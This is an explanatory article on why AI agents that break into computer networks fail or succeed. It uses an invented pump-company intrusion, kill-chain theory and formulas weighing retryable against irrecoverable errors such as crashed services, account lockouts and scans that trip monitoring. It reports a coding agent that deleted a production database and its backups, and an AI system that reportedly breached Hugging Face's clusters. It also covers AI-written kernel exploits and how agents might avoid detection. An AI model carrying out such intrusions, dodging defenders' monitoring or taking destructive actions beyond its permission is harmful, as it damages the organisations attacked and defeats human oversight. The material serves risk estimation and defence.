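# Irrecoverable errors in AI-run network intrusions: crashed services, account lockouts and noisy actions

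## How a network intrusion works and what a mistake can cost

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with the steps the intruder then takes towards a goal, such as copying files or shutting machines down. For most of computing's history, people carried out those steps themselves or wrote programs that followed fixed rules. AI agents can now carry out many of them. These agents are language models that run commands on a computer, read the results and choose what to do next. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which one such system got into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then moved through its internal clusters.

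An agent's chance of finishing a long intrusion depends on its skill and on what happens after it makes a mistake. A retryable error is a failed attempt after which the intruder can try the same step again with little setback. An irrecoverable error is a failed or noticed action that ends the intruder's chances at a stated level, which can range from one machine to a whole series of attacks.

### One intrusion from entry to goal

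In this invented example, a company makes industrial pumps and employs 800 people. An AI agent's task is to copy the drawings for an unreleased pump, which are on a file server inside the company's network. The agent cannot reach that server from the internet, but it can reach a few internet-facing machines, including a web service where customers download manuals.

The agent begins by learning what it can about those machines. It finds that the manuals service runs old software with a known flaw, so it sends the service an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. The web server now runs the agent's commands, which gives the agent a foothold, meaning a machine or account inside the network that it controls and works from.

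To get from a foothold on a web server to the drawings, the agent has to keep its access when the machine restarts, find out what other machines exist, and get permission to use them. Permission usually comes from credentials, which are passwords, keys and other secrets that prove identity to a system. The agent finds an engineer's credentials in a file, logs in to a second machine, gains wider permissions there, reaches the file server and sends the drawings out. Each thing the agent has to achieve before it can continue is a step, and a step may take several attempts.

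Security staff share a vocabulary for describing intrusions, called ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. Version 20, current since October 2026 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), sorts the behaviour into 15 goals, from reconnaissance to "impact", which covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. The pump intrusion involves most of them. One of the goals, stealth, has no fixed place in the order because an intruder needs it throughout.

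Meanwhile, the company's machines keep records. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an "event" as anything observable that involves a computer, such as a login attempt or a software update. Monitoring means continuously collecting and checking these events. There are far too many for people to read, so software filters them and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A person or a program then has to decide whether the alert describes a real incident and, if it does, act on it.

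Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the response to an intrusion into parts. Containment stops the intrusion from spreading, for instance by moving an infected machine to an isolated network. Eradication removes the intruder's ways back in: malicious programs, breached accounts and the flaw that let the intruder in. Staff then restore machines from clean backups or rebuild them, and they may also replace the hardware if the intruder is very capable. Eviction means removing the intruder by cutting access, revoking credentials and rebuilding machines.

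### The same agent fixing a program

Suppose the pump company had instead hired the agent to fix a bug in its stock-control program. The agent edits a copy of the program, runs the tests, and edits again if any fail. If it breaks something, it restores the files from a version-control system, which holds every earlier state. The fortieth attempt can start from the same code as the first, and the agent has thirty-nine failures to learn from. Nobody is working against it, and the program doesn't get harder to fix over time. Even an agent that succeeds only once in twenty tries will probably fix the bug, given enough tries and a test that reliably shows when it has succeeded (the next section has the formula).

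This contrast has limits, because software errors can be undone only if someone has kept a copy that the agent cannot damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, includes the case of PocketOS, a company whose coding agent was doing a routine job on a test system. The agent used an access token that was meant for managing domain names but also allowed it to delete live data. It deleted the production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds.

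An intruder in someone else's network has no such copy. It can practise on its own machines beforehand, but it should expect the real network to differ from them. It cannot save the state of the pump company's network on Monday and restore it on Tuesday, and the company's staff may change the network in response to its actions.

### A crash, a lockout and a noticed scan

At the point of entry, the agent's exploit could crash the manuals service instead of taking control of it. An exploit pushes a program into a state its makers didn't plan for, and an exploit that is slightly wrong can break the program. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems, face the same risk. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing warns that a test may leave systems inoperable, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. There is some evidence of the problem among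 AI agents too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) has a category for failures in which an agent used the correct exploit but found the service unresponsive or degraded, probably because an earlier agent's attempt had damaged it.

If the manuals service restarts by itself within a minute, the crash only delays the agent briefly. If it stays down, the agent can no longer get in through it, and an administrator will eventually look into the cause. The crash may also be evidence of the intrusion, though it is weak evidence on its own because programs crash for innocent reasons every day. MITRE's *Exploitation for Client Execution* (2018), which covers attacks on programs such as browsers and document readers, recommends looking first for a crash or abnormal exit and then for further signs, such as new files and unexpected outgoing connections.

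The lockout comes later, when the agent tries to log in. Suppose the file on the web server held only the engineer's user name, and the agent tries to guess the password. After a few wrong guesses, the login system locks the account. MITRE's *Brute Force* calls guessing risky for this reason, depending on the organisation's policy on failed logins. How much the lockout sets the agent back also depends on what other access it has. If it has three other engineers' accounts, it has lost very little. If this was the only account that could open the file server, the agent has to wait for the lock to lift or find another route. The engineer can't log in on Monday morning either, and may ring the IT desk.

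The last mistake is a scan, in which the agent contacts every machine on the internal network within a few minutes to see which ones answer. The agent gets its map of the network, but the web server has never behaved like this before, so the monitoring software raises an alert. An analyst might disconnect the server within the hour, or the alert might sit unread for a week. How often alerts lead to the agent's eviction is an empirical question.

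The agent usually finds out about a crash or a lockout quickly, because the service stops answering or the login fails, but it gets no sign that its scan has raised an alert. Defenders may even leave it running on purpose. Nelson and colleagues mention organisations that redirect an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can watch and gather evidence, though they add that the delay can be dangerous. An agent's own log can therefore show a run of successes in an intrusion that has already failed, and an estimate that uses only such logs will put the rate of irrecoverable errors too low.

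### What the intruder loses

Calling an error irrecoverable is too vague unless we also say what the intruder can no longer recover. The table sets out five levels, with the pump company as the example.

| Level | What the intruder loses | At the pump company | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | One try at a step | A wrong password that triggers no lock | Everything; the error is retryable |
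| Foothold | A machine or account it was working from | An analyst disconnects the web server | Other footholds, or a new way in |
| Target | Any realistic route to the goal in this organisation | Staff evict the agent everywhere and fix the flaw | Other organisations |
| Tool | An exploit or other means of attack | The software's maker patches the flaw | Existing footholds, and victims who do not patch |
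| Campaign | The whole series of intrusions | Investigators shut down the operation behind the agent | Little or nothing |

An error can cost the agent its foothold on one machine without ending the intrusion. When the analyst disconnects the web server, the agent loses that foothold for good, but if it is already on the second machine, the intrusion continues. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that skips the search for other affected machines, or does it superficially, may unknowingly let an incident continue indefinitely elsewhere.

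The intruder's purpose matters just as much. If the pump company evicts a criminal group that is working through a list of 500 companies, the group can move on to the next one, but a competitor who wants these particular drawings has failed completely. People who agree on every fact about the eviction can still disagree about whether the attack failed, because they have different levels in mind.

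Losing a tool is different because the damage reaches beyond the place where the error happened. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) describe a March 2009 case at Lockheed Martin, the US defence contractor where they worked. On 3 March the company's response team caught an email with a malicious PDF, sent to five employees. The PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had documented but not yet patched. The next day the team blocked a second email that came from the same address and used the same exploit.

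On 23 March a third email arrived with a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. Such an exploit is valuable because no patch exists for it. But the attackers had connected to their email service from the same internet address as on 4 March, and had included an identical back door, a program that would have let them return at will. The defenders recognised the overlap and stopped the attack. Microsoft publicly acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May. Reusing an old address was a minor mistake, but it exposed an exploit that might have worked on many other targets. The exploit lost its value only gradually, since it would have kept working on any computer without the patch.

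### The kill chain, the intruder's dilemma and an older saying

The same paper is a main source of the idea that one failure can stop an intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine on targeting, where it describes a process that any single deficiency will interrupt. Their version for intrusions has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target.
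2. Weaponization, which joins an exploit to a program for remote control.
3. Delivery of the result to the target.
4. Exploitation, when the intruder's code runs.
5. Installation of a lasting back door.
6. Command and control, the link back to the intruder.
7. Actions on objectives, such as stealing data or moving to other machines.

An intruder has to get through all seven stages, so one effective countermeasure at any stage stops the intrusion. For a single attempt, this is close to true by definition. The model is less detailed about activity inside the network, where nearly everything the agent did at the pump company after securing its foothold belongs to stage seven.

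Attackers can also return after the chain is broken. Lockheed Martin's attackers came back the next day, and again nineteen days after that. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, and that defenders can learn to recognise whatever is reused. With each failed attempt, the attacker has to change more in order to succeed. They conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, provided defenders adapt faster than attackers do. That is a demanding condition, and their case study covers only three emails to a company with a skilled response team, which many companies lack. The argument also assumes that changing tools is expensive, so an AI agent that can rewrite its tools for every target at little expense would weaken it. But many copies of one model may behave in similar ways that defenders learn to spot.

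In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security practitioner and teacher Richard Bejtlich (2009) accepts the usual complaint that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation, but adds that defenders need to detect only one sign of the intruder to begin a response. The chance of discovery rises as the intruder spreads to more machines. The response may still be slow or incomplete, however, and detection depends on how much the defenders can see. Bejtlich notes that this is often outside the security team's control because other departments own the machines.

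Both arguments push against an older saying, that attackers have to be right only once while defenders have to be right every time. Sanabria (2023), in *Myths and Lies in InfoSec*, lists it among the field's myths. It does have a serious argument behind it, though, and Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, put numbers on it. Suppose that a large program has a million bugs, and that any particular bug turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, and so has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's one. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his own assumptions; the corrected figures favour the attacker even more.)

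Anderson's attacker can search for a way in on a private copy of the software. If the software crashes, the attacker can restart it. No account gets locked and no analyst is watching, so the attacker can try again after nearly any error. David Bianco makes the general point in his talk *Five Lies & a Truth* that the saying covers only the initial point of entry, which is a narrow slice of an attack. Once inside, the intruder needs a run of successes on machines that other people own and may be watching. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that monitoring reverses the saying at this point, so that attackers are the ones who have to be perfect, because a single mistake could alert the defenders.

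An intruder can make many small errors in a network where nobody reads the alerts, so it doesn't have to be perfect once inside. Being right only once may not be enough for entry either, since a single flaw in a web server may lead nowhere useful. The old saying that an attacker has to be right only once does apply, however, when the attacker has many targets and would be content with any of them. A group that tries a thousand companies can make an irrecoverable error at 999 of them and still get what it wanted from the last, provided that none of those errors makes it lose the tool or the whole campaign.

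## Calculating the odds when some errors cannot be retried

In the calculations that follow, an error counts as irrecoverable only if it ends the agent's chance of getting the pump drawings, so losing one of several footholds does not count.

### One try per step, then many

Suppose an intrusion has n steps, the agent gets one attempt at each, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, regardless of what happened before. The chance of passing every step is then sⁿ. With 20 steps and s = 0.60, that is 0.000037, or about one in 27,000. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. The paper offers this only as a baseline, because real agents can recover from errors.

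*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task an agent can complete. The number of steps is the logarithm of the desired success rate divided by the logarithm of the accuracy per step. For a 50% success rate, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the task length from about 69 steps to about 138. Small gains in accuracy near 100% therefore allow much longer tasks, although this derivation also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake.

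If the agent can retry a failed step without consequences, the chance that m attempts all fail is (1 − s)ᵐ, so the chance of passing within m attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. An agent that fixes a bug only once in twenty tries has an 87% chance of fixing it within 40 tries and a 99% chance within 90. In the 20-step intrusion with s = 0.60, ten harmless tries at each step would raise the overall chance of success from one in 27,000 to 99.8% with no change in the agent's skill, and unlimited tries would raise it to 100%.

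### When a failure can be final

A real intrusion falls between these extremes, because only some failures are harmless. Let each attempt succeed with chance s, fail in a retryable way with chance r, or end in an irrecoverable error with chance f. These are the only possibilities, so s + r + f = 1.

Call the chance of eventually passing the step P. The first attempt may succeed, which has chance s. Or it may fail retryably, which has chance r, and then the agent is back where it started and its chance of passing is P again. An irrecoverable error adds nothing. So:

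P = s + rP

Moving rP to the left gives P(1 − r) = s. Since 1 − r is the same as s + f, the result is:

P = s / (s + f)

The retryable failures have dropped out of the calculation. The dice game craps works in the same way. A player whose first roll is a 4 keeps rolling until another 4 wins or a 7 loses, and any other roll only makes the game longer. Three of the 36 combinations of two dice make a 4 and six make a 7, so the player's chance of winning is 3/9, or one in three.

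If each attempt has a 60% chance of success (s), a 35% chance of a failure the agent can retry (r) and a 5% chance of an irrecoverable error (f), the agent passes a step with probability s/(s + f) = 0.60/0.65, or 92.3%. Its chance of passing 20 steps in a row is 0.923²⁰, or about 20%. Without retries, it would have almost no chance of passing all 20, and if all its failures were harmless, it would be almost certain to succeed. The formula allows unlimited retries, but the agent rarely needs many. With a limit of five attempts per step, its overall chance is still 18%.

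A much clumsier agent can have the same odds. If s = 0.12, r = 0.87 and f = 0.01, the chance of passing a step is 0.12/0.13, again 92.3%. This agent fails at about seven attempts out of eight, but only one attempt in a hundred ends in an irrecoverable error. It needs about 154 attempts to complete an intrusion, compared with 31 for the first agent. The formula leaves out the time those extra attempts take and the traces they leave, both of which matter when defenders are racing to respond.

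Every attempt at a step, including a retry, carries a risk of an irrecoverable error. The agent in the example has a 95% chance of avoiding such an error on each attempt and makes about one and a half attempts per step, so its chance of avoiding one across all 20 steps is lower than 95% raised to the 20th power, or 36%. That figure would be right only for an agent that never needed a retry.

### Skill against caution

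If the agent's makers raise s from 0.60 to 0.90 and leave f at 0.05, the chance of passing a step rises to 0.90/0.95, and the overall chance rises from 20% to 34%. If they leave s at 0.60 and halve f to 0.025, the overall chance rises to 44%. Halving the rate of irrecoverable errors helps more here than removing more than three quarters of the other failures.

We can see why by writing the overall chance as 1/(1 + f/s)ⁿ. Only the ratio f/s matters, so halving f has the same effect as doubling s, but s cannot double from 0.60. With f at 0.05, s can be at most 0.95, which still gives only the 36% chance from the shortcut above.

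s and f are probably correlated. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) gave ten openly available AI models a simulated network with faults to repair, one command at a time. They replayed every command in a model of the network and counted how many broken elements remained. Within a window of three actions, the models made progress on 17% to 52% of turns and did damage on 0.9% to 41.9%. Models that repaired more networks did much less damage, and the two weakest did damage more often than they made progress.

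Damage rates therefore varied far more between models than progress rates did. If intrusion is similar, an estimate that raises s for a newer model but keeps the old f will be too low. However, the comparison is loose because the models were repairing a network and could usually undo the damage with another command.

### How rare irrecoverable errors have to be

The odds are even when 1/(1 + f/s)ⁿ equals one half. Then 1 + f/s is the nth root of 2, and f/s is that root minus 1. For more than a few steps, f/s is close to ln(2)/n, or roughly 0.69/n.

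| Steps | f/s for even odds, exact | 0.693/n | Successful attempts per irrecoverable error | f if s = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0718 | 0.0693 | 14 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 0.0234 | 0.0231 | 43 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.00696 | 0.00693 | 144 | 0.0042 |

For even odds of completing the 20-step intrusion, the ratio would have to be 0.035. The agent's actual ratio is 0.083, more than twice as high, and its chance of success falls below even at the ninth step. A 90% chance of completing 100 steps would require at most about one irrecoverable error per 950 successful attempts.

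Rates this low are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.0042, a tester would need to observe more than 700 attempts with no irrecoverable errors. A handful of successful trial runs therefore can't support a claim that an agent has even odds over 100 steps, because that claim depends on f being very low.

The number of steps also affects the answer. If one analyst splits "move to the file server" into three steps and another counts it as one, they need different values of f for the same intrusion. Either division works if each analyst measures s and f for their own steps, but a value of f measured for small steps will give far too high a chance when applied to large ones.

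### Half-lives and declining hazards

Many studies have measured how AI agents' success falls as tasks get longer, but nearly all of the data comes from tasks that allow retries. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

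Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that a simple model with a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results on 170 tasks. In this model, an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. The chance of success therefore falls exponentially with task length. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is one half raised to the power t/T, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

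The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

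The intruder in the 20-step example also has a constant hazard. Its chance of an irrecoverable error is 7.7% at every step, which gives a half-life of 8.7 steps.

Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. The chance of surviving to length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the scale and κ sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and declines when κ is below 1. When the hazard declines, an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

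In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this. He noted that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well, but that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The change matters most far from the 50% horizon. At twice that horizon, the chance of success is 25% under a constant hazard and 35% with κ = 0.6. At ten times the horizon, the figures are 0.1% and 6%. For tasks shorter than the horizon, however, κ = 0.6 gives a lower chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability on 52-second tasks under a constant hazard, but only on tasks of about three seconds with κ = 0.6.

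METR's curve, the log-logistic, fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull and gave a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord slightly favoured the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figures, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

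### Does the hazard really decline?

The average failure rate across many tasks can fall over time even if the agent gets no safer as it works through any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The average at the start is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most of the 10% tasks have failed, so nearly all the tasks still running are 1% tasks, and the average among them has fallen to 1.5%.

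Ord had raised this possibility in his first essay. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a curve fitted across different tasks can't separate a change within a task from differences between tasks, but repeated runs of the same task can. METR's repeated runs suggest large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

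Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost linearly elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a fixed hazard per human minute can't be right for both ranges.

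Neither fit should be applied to intrusions unchanged. METR's agents work on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, with no other party in the environment and fairly loose limits on resources. They can usually retry after a failed attempt, so when they fail a task, it is probably because they couldn't do a step at all or didn't notice their own mistake. The fitted hazard is little help in estimating f, because in most of these environments an agent has few ways to fail the whole task through one bad attempt.

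A time horizon works better as a separate factor. Suppose an agent would complete half of retryable tasks as hard as the pump intrusion, and would have a 20% chance of avoiding irrecoverable errors. If the two kinds of failure are independent, its chance of success is about 10%. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so even the 50% figure is a guess for a long intrusion.

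The lesson about mixtures does apply here, because networks differ as tasks do. Suppose f is 0.01 in half of all networks (the lax ones) and 0.09 in the other half (the strict ones), with s at 0.60 in both. The average f is 0.05, as before, but the agent has a 72% chance in the lax networks and a 6% chance in the strict ones. Its average chance is 39%, nearly double the 20% that the formula gives for the average f. An agent that is still running at step 15 is probably in a lax network, so its measured hazard would decline even if it never became more careful.

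### Checking before acting

An agent might look over each action before taking it. Suppose this check catches a share c of the actions that would have caused an irrecoverable error, and the agent then tries something else. Those errors become retryable, so f shrinks to (1 − c)f and the chance of passing a step becomes:

P = s / (s + (1 − c)f)

In the 20-step example, c = 0.5 has the same effect as halving f and gives a 44% overall chance of success. With c = 0.8, the chance is 72%. The check may also reject good actions by mistake, but this lowers the chance only slightly as long as the agent can try again. If the check with c = 0.8 also blocked a tenth of the actions that would have succeeded, the chance would fall to 69%.

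The most impressive figure for how large c can be comes from *Look Before You Leap*, in which Althoubi (2026) built an automatic command checker and tested it on 9,930 commands. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of valid ones, or 7% in a version that abstained when unsure. If c were that high for irrecoverable errors, the 20-step chance would be about 93%. But the checker tests whether a command is well formed and whether the program accepts its options, so a command that crashes a service or sets off an alert can still pass. Althoubi states that valid commands with harmful effects are outside its scope.

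*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment, in which agents were falsely accused of making mistakes in correct work. Many then damaged the work while trying to fix it. A gate that intercepted rollbacks, deletions and similar actions cut this damage by about 72%. A gate with that value of c would raise the odds in the example from 20% to 63%. But deletions are easy to recognise in advance, while an intruder often can't tell which login or scan will cause an irrecoverable error.

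A check is also likely to be better at catching immediate damage than trouble that arrives several steps later. Labarta and colleagues tested a second language model as a judge of each planned command. For harm caused by the command itself, the judge scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For harm appearing by the end of the run, it scored only 0.60, partly because that harm also depended on what the agent did next. The judge also had information about which machines could reach each other, and an intruder usually knows less about the network.

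Agents do not seem to be good at this unaided. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and science tasks and found 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Some of these runs still counted as successes. A separate check can help with errors the agent would not think to question, but only if someone builds it to recognise them.

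### A few dangerous steps

So far, f has been the same at every step. If it differs, the overall chance of success is the product of each step's s/(s + f). When f/s is small at every step, a good shortcut is to add up these ratios. If the total is about 0.69, the odds are about even.

Suppose 16 of the 20 steps have f = 0.01 and the other four have f = 0.21, with s = 0.60 throughout. The average f is still 0.05, and the overall chance of success is 23%. Reducing f to zero at the 16 steps would raise that chance to only 30%, while halving f at the other four would raise it to 40%.

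Estimators should therefore focus on finding the dangerous steps and measuring f there. An agent's average error rate over a whole run can hide these steps, especially since most of its actions may be harmless. About half of the commands in Labarta and colleagues' runs only inspected the network and changed nothing. Including such commands would make f look small but wouldn't help measure the error rate on the attempts that put the intrusion at risk.

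### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same odds. But an agent that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail the same step in the same way no matter how many times it retries. Suppose one step in 50 is impossible for the agent. Over 20 steps, the chance of meeting no impossible step is 67%, so the overall chance of success falls from 20% to 13%.

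Steps also affect each other. Rahman and colleagues labelled each step of the software and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in computer use. After an incorrect step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Only 30.5% of runs with a mistake went on to solve the task. Some of the gap in error rates may exist because hard tasks produce several errors in a row, but Sinha and colleagues also found a direct effect. The more errors they planted in a model's record of its earlier answers, the worse the model did on later turns. Models that reasoned at length before answering didn't show this effect, so it may be weaker in current agents.

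Wang and colleagues describe a simple model in which uncorrected errors can lead to irrecoverable failure. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting them at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that f can depend on how quickly the agent notices an error, so it isn't a fixed property of an action.

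Dependence between errors can lower or raise the odds of success. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, one model completed 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% expected if its errors were independent. But three of the strongest models completed at least 79% of the longest tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, calls independent errors a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and reports that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. If intrusions followed that pattern, more of them would succeed completely, and more would collapse early, than the formula gives for the same average error rate.

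Alternative routes can change the answer even more. Suppose the agent has one spare foothold, which lets it survive a single otherwise irrecoverable error at any of the 20 steps and resume where it was. Its chance of success rises from 20% to 51%. With a second, independent route at every step, the chance would be 89%. These are high estimates, because one discovery may lead the defenders to close several routes together. Still, an estimate that assumes losing a foothold always means losing the target will be much too low for an agent with several ways to continue.

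Finally, f may rise with each retry. A retry can do harm even when the agent believes nothing has happened. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that retried after losing a confirmation message repeated an outside effect in 53% of trials. Suppose f starts at 0.05 and grows by 0.05 with each attempt at the same step, while s stays at 0.60. The overall chance of success falls from 20% to 10%. For the clumsier agent, with s = 0.12 and f starting at 0.01 and growing by 0.01 each time, the chance falls from 20% to about 0.1%, because it needs so many more attempts. Retryable failures now affect the result, so an agent that succeeds early has a large advantage over one that merely has a low f. With account lockouts the rise is abrupt, since f stays near zero until the last permitted guess and then jumps.

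## Failed exploits and crashed services

When the agent sends its exploit to the pump company's manuals service, the attempt can succeed, fail harmlessly or crash something. Only some crashes cause the agent a lasting loss, so the crash part of f at this step is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that a crash causes such a loss. Researchers have measured exploit reliability fairly well, which helps with estimating the first chance, but the evidence on the second is mostly individual cases.

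### Why some flaws are safe to try and others are not

Some flaws cause a program to treat an outsider's input as an instruction. For example, a web page might insert whatever a visitor types into a database query, so a visitor who types query language can get the database to run it. If the attempt is slightly wrong, the database usually returns an error and the program moves on to the next request. The intruder can tell whether the attempt worked and can try again.

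Memory errors are riskier to exploit. A running program keeps its data in memory alongside records it needs to keep running, such as the location of the code to run next. A memory error can let input overwrite those records. To take control, the exploit has to put the right values in the right places, but the layout of memory depends on the software version, what the machine has been doing and defences that deliberately shuffle it. An exploit that misses can leave invalid values in those records, and the program often crashes.

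A crash in the kernel, the core of the operating system, brings down the whole machine, while a crash in an ordinary program usually ends only that program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 898 exploit-writing tasks, gives several reasons why kernel exploits are hard to get right. All the processes on a machine share the kernel's memory, so other programs disturb its layout. Many kernel flaws also depend on a race between two operations, whose timing the attacker can't fully control. A small change of version or configuration can also alter how the kernel behaves.

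### Grades and measurements

Penetration testers have long needed to know which exploits might break a client's systems. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, gives each one a rank.

| Rank | What it means |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the service |
| Great | Detects the target's version, or checks it, and adapts |
| Good | Works on the most common version, without detecting it |
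| Normal | Reliable, but only on a specific, less common version |
| Average | Generally unreliable, but succeeds at least 50% of the time on common platforms |
| Low | Succeeds less than 50% of the time on common platforms |
| Manual | Succeeds 15% of the time or less, or needs special configuration |

The top rank is for flaws of the first kind, such as database injection, and excludes nearly all memory errors. The rank depends on how likely an exploit is to disrupt the service, according to *Using Exploits* by Rapid7, the company behind the project. In 2009 the project added a filter that runs only exploits above a chosen rank, and Rapid7's *Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2009) lists fewer crashed machines as one of the filter's benefits.

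These ranks are useful for sorting exploits but are a poor source for f. Only the bottom three come with numbers, and those are success rates. With a 50% success rate, the other half of attempts could crash the target or do nothing. The middle ranks mostly describe how well an exploit copes with different versions, so the risk is lower for an intruder who already knows exactly what the target is running.

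Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Playing for K(H)eaps*, measured exploit reliability directly. They ran exploits for 17 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel 5,000 times each on virtual machines, some idle and some busy with a simulated web-server workload. They counted a run as complete only when the exploit succeeded or the kernel crashed, so that exploits that quietly retry would gain no advantage. Their success rate is therefore s/(s + f), as defined in the previous section, for an intruder who loses everything in a crash.

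The table averages their results for individual exploits.

| Version of the exploit | Idle machine | Busy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Without tuning (17 exploits) | 52% | 26% |
| As published by its human author (12 exploits) | 80% | 54% |
| With the researchers' best combination of tuning methods (17 exploits) | 97% | 85% |

Success rates for individual exploits can differ greatly from the averages. One untuned exploit worked 96% of the time on an idle machine and 0.3% of the time on a busy one, but tuning raised its success rate on the busy machine to 99.5%. Another stayed below 1% on the busy machine whatever the researchers did. An estimate for a particular exploit based on the average could be much too high or much too low.

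Expert judgement was a poor substitute for testing. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had experience writing kernel exploits, and seven believed that one common tuning method would help with every main type of kernel memory flaw. On idle machines, the method lowered the success rate of nine of the 17 exploits, in one case from 98% to 0.1%.

The tests used a kernel version from early 2018, and every exploit ran from inside the machine. The figures are therefore most relevant to an intruder who already has a foothold and wants wider permissions, and less relevant to an attack from the internet on something like the manuals service.

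### Exploits written by AI

The best figures for AI-written exploits are surprisingly high. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 public security fixes for the Linux kernel and had it look for ways to attack Android phones that had not yet received them. The agent triggered 38 flaws and wrote working exploits for 17. The researchers then ran each exploit ten times, each time on a freshly started virtual phone.

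The median success rate was 90%. Seven exploits worked all ten times, while one of the two worst worked three times and the other once, so the mean must be between 82% and 86%. That is close to what Zeng and colleagues achieved on busy machines with careful tuning. But the flaws, kernels and workloads were different, so this doesn't establish that the agent writes more reliable exploits than people do.

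Shehada and Qian found that reliability depended mainly on whether the exploit had to win a race and whether it could miss and retry without crashing the kernel. The seven perfect exploits either relied little on chance or checked the state of memory before doing anything risky. The checks that prevent a share c of errors, as described in the previous section, can therefore be built into the exploit itself. Some unreliable exploits were cheap to repair. The agent improved one from four successes in ten to ten in ten for less than $8 of model use, but another was still at three in ten after $305.

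The 10% failure rate is only an upper limit on the crash rate, because any run that didn't take control and read a protected file counted as a failure, even if the phone didn't crash. Ten runs is also a very small sample. An exploit with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about one time in 20.

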